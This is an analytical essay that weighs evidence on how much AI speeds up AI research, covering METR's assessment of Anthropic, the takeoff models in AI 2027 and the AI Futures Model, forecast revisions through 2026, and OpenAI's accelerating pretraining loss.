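In AI 2027's scenario, AI speeds up software progress by 1.5x in early 2026. This is difficult to check because the obvious experiment, comparing how fast programmers work with and without AI, no longer works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran it in 2025 and found that experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI, although they believed it was helping. Bowley (2026) reports in *METR's developer productivity research* that the follow-up failed because too many programmers now refuse to work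 without AI.

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. A month earlier, Anthropic had estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from about 1% early in the year. Humans still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

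Writing more code doesn't speed up research by the same factor. In June, when the increase in code was 8x, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledged that this overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) calculated in July that 8x would still make researchers more than twice as productive, though some colleagues disagreed. In the simplest version of his model, if coding is a third of the value of a researcher's work, 8 times as much code doubles the researcher's output and 45 times as much raises it 3.6-fold. By Redwood Research's formula, those gains would speed up software progress by 1.5x and 2x. These estimates assume that the extra code is as useful as the old code, which is doubtful when code takes so little effort to write.

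Employee surveys haven't measured the speedup much better. When Anthropic polled 130 of its staff, the median answer was that AI had raised their output fourfold. Redwood Research doubted a similar 4x figure in April and guessed that AI helped about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times faster. By Redwood's formula, that would make software progress about 1.3x faster, slightly below AI 2027's figure. METR wrote in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

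The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise them. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

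METR's 2x covers all progress, including the part that comes from bigger training runs, which AI 2027's multiplier leaves out, but the two figures are probably close. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI. If software drives two thirds of progress, as Redwood Research assumes, then AI was making software progress about 1.9 times faster. A steady climb from AI 2027's 1.5x in early 2026 to 5x in March 2027 would reach about 3x in October. Anthropic was probably behind that pace, though the pace is within METR's range of uncertainty.

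METR's estimate of 1.9x from benchmark scores depends heavily on how the scores are analyzed. Other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4x. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

These gains come mainly from AI helping human researchers. AI has done less well in tests of whether it can do the research by itself. In July, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reported a test that gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

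Other researchers got a similar result with a benchmark of 140 tasks. In each task, an agent has to improve one component of a machine learning system and show that the improvement carries over to other settings and scales. The agents were far from reliably beating methods designed by people, and they were better at tuning existing methods than at inventing new ones.

AI 2027 predicts roughly this order, with coding first and research taste later. AI already shows some signs of taste. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed. But those models judged ideas people had already proposed, and a superhuman AI researcher would also have to come up with its own.

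## Would faster research lead to superintelligence within a year?

AI 2027 calls the period between the superhuman coder and superintelligence "takeoff", and Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to last about a year. They estimate that unaided humans with the same chips would need more than a century. The forecast depends on how quickly research gets harder and on whether the AI researchers improve fast enough to keep up.

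### How a century becomes a year

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide takeoff into three gaps. Between the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence they add a "superintelligent AI researcher", which exceeds the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one. For each gap they estimate the human-only time, meaning how long a fixed staff with fixed hardware would need without help from AI:

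| Gap | Human-only time (80% interval) | Multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5x to 25x | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25x to 250x | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250x to 2,000x | 0.16 years |

The first row also includes a 15% chance of no gap, because the first superhuman coder might be just as good at the rest of AI research.

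In their simulation, the multiplier rises exponentially as the work in each gap gets done. They don't print a formula, but this reconstruction reproduces their medians. If a gap of H human-only years begins at a multiplier of a and ends at b, the calendar time in years is:

(H/a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)

H/a is the time the gap would take if research stayed at its starting speed. The rest of the formula accounts for the speedup along the way. For the second gap, 19/25 is 0.76 years, and the speedup cuts it to 0.30. For the third, 95/250 is 0.38 years, which falls to 0.16. The first gap comes to 0.40 years, but the 15% chance of no gap lowers the median to 0.34.

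The three medians add up to nine months, which matches the time from March to December 2027 in the story. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence is later, April 2028, because a gap can last decades longer than its median but only a few months less. Their 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and even that is too narrow because the simulation treats the multipliers as known.

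If the true multipliers were all half as large, takeoff would only take twice as long, about 1.7 years by the formula. But a takeoff of about a year requires the multiplier to keep growing. If it stayed at 5x throughout, the same 118 years of work would take 24 years.

The forecasting company FutureSearch, which contributed to AI 2027's supplements, expected a slower takeoff. Its forecasters' combined median was 0.55 years for the first gap and one year for the second. They thought humans alone could cross the second gap in 11.5 years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, so their medians imply much less help from AI, an average speedup of roughly 12x rather than more than 60x. FutureSearch (2025) also expected the superhuman coder to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures Project's own forecasters did.

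### How quickly does research get harder?

The 19 years come from a simple model of diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that human-only research would take about 10 years to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and 5 more to build a superhuman AI researcher. So raising the total effort 1.5-fold, from 10 years to 15, takes AI from the median researcher's level to the best one's. The next gap is twice as large, so the total has to grow 1.5-fold twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years.

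The key quantity in this model is r, the number of times the value of AI labor doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Going from median to best makes research about 5 times faster, or 2.3 doublings, and takes only 0.6 doublings of effort, so r is about 4.

If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the extra difficulty of the next one, so progress accelerates even without new chips. If r is below 1, progress slows down. The table shows how long research would take to go from 25x to 2,000x, starting with 15 years of cumulative effort and keeping r constant:

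| r | Time from 25x to 2,000x | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 months | 0.6 |
| 2 | 6 months | 0.7 |
| 1.2 | 19 months | 0.9 |
| 1 | 2.6 years | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 6 years | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 95 years | 2.0 |

Tom Davidson's best guess in 2022 was an r of 2, which he later lowered to 1.2. He gave a 50% chance that full automation of AI research would compress three years of normal progress into one. With an r of 1.2, superintelligence would still follow the superhuman AI researcher within two years. However, Davidson's r counts gains in the number of parallel workers, and adding workers speeds up research less than proportionally, so 19 months is probably too short for his view.

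Erdil and Barnett expect r to be near or below 1 once it reflects the need for experiments and data. If it starts higher, they expect it to fall below 1 soon. If they are right, the last two gaps would take years to cross, long enough for new chips to matter more than the feedback from software.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the usual way of measuring r misses new capabilities. Researchers typically ask how much less computing power a 2025 algorithm needs to match an AI from 2015. They could also ask how much more a 2015 algorithm would need to match an AI from 2025. That answer might be far larger, or no amount might be enough. The supplement compares this to chess, where even billions of years of study wouldn't let Magnus Carlsen beat the best computer programs. Davidson already doubles his estimate to allow for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling isn't enough.

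AI 2027 is probably right that efficiency measures miss something, but that doesn't establish that r is 4. That value comes from a guess, not a measurement, that humans would need 5 years to get from the median researcher to the superhuman one, with an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. With 10 years instead, r drops to 2.3 and the 19 years become 60.

Their multipliers also imply a lower r. Between 25x and 250x, research speed doubles 3.3 times while cumulative effort doubles 1.2 times, so r is about 2.8. Between 250x and 2,000x, r is about 1.6. This fits their expectation that r will fall as AI approaches the limits of intelligence, but nobody knows where those limits are. By default, Epoch AI's GATE model of AI automation caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level, while Davidson's default cap is a trillion times. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider Epoch AI's limit far too low, and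 guess that choosing experiments better could by itself make AI research at least 1,000 times more productive than the best humans can make it.

Holding hardware fixed simplifies these forecasts but lengthens the predicted takeoff. This makes little difference if takeoff lasts months. But over several years, a company whose computing power more than triples every year, as Dean projects, would overcome many of the obstacles that stop the slowest simulations.

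### The model that replaced it

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced both AI 2027's takeoff forecast and its separate model of when the superhuman coder would arrive. The new model includes growth in computing power and treats coding and research taste as separate skills.

It also starts from an easier milestone. An automated coder can replace a company's entire coding staff, but unlike a superhuman coder, it doesn't have to be 30 times faster than the best engineer or outnumber the company's engineers 30 to 1. The new definition of a superhuman AI researcher also omits both requirements. An automated coder should therefore arrive before a superhuman coder, and a takeoff that starts from it should last longer.

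In the new model, coding, experiments and research taste combine into research effort. Effort accumulates into a research stock, and software improves as the stock grows. Better software gives the AIs better research taste, which increases research effort again.

Whether this loop accelerates depends on M, the rate at which research taste improves as AI becomes more capable, and β, the rate at which the research stock has to grow to produce those gains in capability. Once AI does all the research, better taste alone accelerates progress if M is greater than β. The ratio M/β plays the same role as r.

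With Lifland's median inputs, M is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so the equivalent of r is about 0.8. Each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. Lifland's median case now implies, as Erdil and Barnett argue, that software can't accelerate without more chips.

Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. For AI 2027, the project inferred r from its guess about human-only time. For the new model, it looked at how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability on various measures.

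A fast takeoff remains quite possible because the inputs are so uncertain. Better research taste alone made progress accelerate in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% the acceleration was at least as strong as in AI 2027's model. Growth in computing power and better coding also speed up progress. After adjusting for factors outside the model, such as AI that speeds up chip production, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year and a 60% chance within three years.

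The project also found that its older model of the superhuman coder's arrival had mistakenly left out diminishing returns before that point. In that model, if AI doubled the speed of research and kept it there, software would improve twice as fast forever, however hard new discoveries became. The takeoff forecast didn't have this error, because it used r to make each gap harder to cross than the last.

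Correcting the error was one reason the superhuman coder's estimated arrival, with median inputs, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Weaker effects of automation before that milestone, including diminishing returns, added about two years. Slower growth in computing power and staff, a limited supply of experiment compute, and revised inputs each added about a year. The blogger titotal had criticized the old arrival model in June 2025, arguing that the data gave little support to its faster-than-exponential growth curve.

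### The forecasts in 2026

The authors' forecasts moved later through 2025, then sooner in 2026:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

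The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. METR measures the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and the project cut its estimates of the doubling time for this length from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 months.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. It added two ways to predict when the automated coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue, and both gave dates close to those from METR's measure. By then the AI Futures Project judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

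Takeoff was also somewhat slower in the August model, because it now included the time a company needs to train a model with its new algorithms before benefiting from them. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the update, worried that real research has other steps that can't be rushed. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and an AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

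The largest change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that an AI able to match top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028.

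Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone has made overall progress 1.7 times faster, which is five months ahead of AI 2027. By another measure, a steady rise in AI 2027's software multipliers, Anthropic would be somewhat behind.

Several methods support the new date. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. Extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives the latest date, mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data about itself, so they aren't independent checks.

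The authors also reran the AI Futures Model, keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. But in August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. A model that gave this speedup such a low probability may be wrong in other ways, and they couldn't settle on an explanation.

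The new evidence bears more on when takeoff might start than on how long it would last. The two are related in the model, because inputs that make AI more useful before full automation tend to make it more useful afterwards. Among the December 2025 simulations that reached the superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerated faster than AI 2027's median case, about twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the link was real. He pointed out that if the milestones came later, companies would have far more chips by then, which could make takeoff very fast. The November update also cites a simple model by Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if software can keep accelerating without more chips, the condition at issue in the original disagreement about r.

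### The acceleration in pretraining

The November forecasts came out 12 days before OpenAI released new evidence of faster progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

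In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February, about seven times as fast. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

This is strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually quickly in 2026, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the improvement. A LessWrong comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI could have made several quick gains by combining that backlog of research with computing power it already had.

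The timing fits gw's explanation, as does the apparent lack of training runs much larger than GPT-4.5's as of February 2026. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI is responsible, the fast pace should continue or increase. Pachocki thinks 2027 could conceivably bring many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession, as has happened in mathematics.

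Pretraining loss also leaves out a large part of what makes models capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve but noted that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

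The mismatch reversed in 2026, when the loss broke sharply from its trend but two broader measures of capability did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens.

The loss curve can't settle the argument over r either, because it shows only the improvements. Estimating r requires knowing how much research effort went into each improvement and how much that improvement then sped up research.
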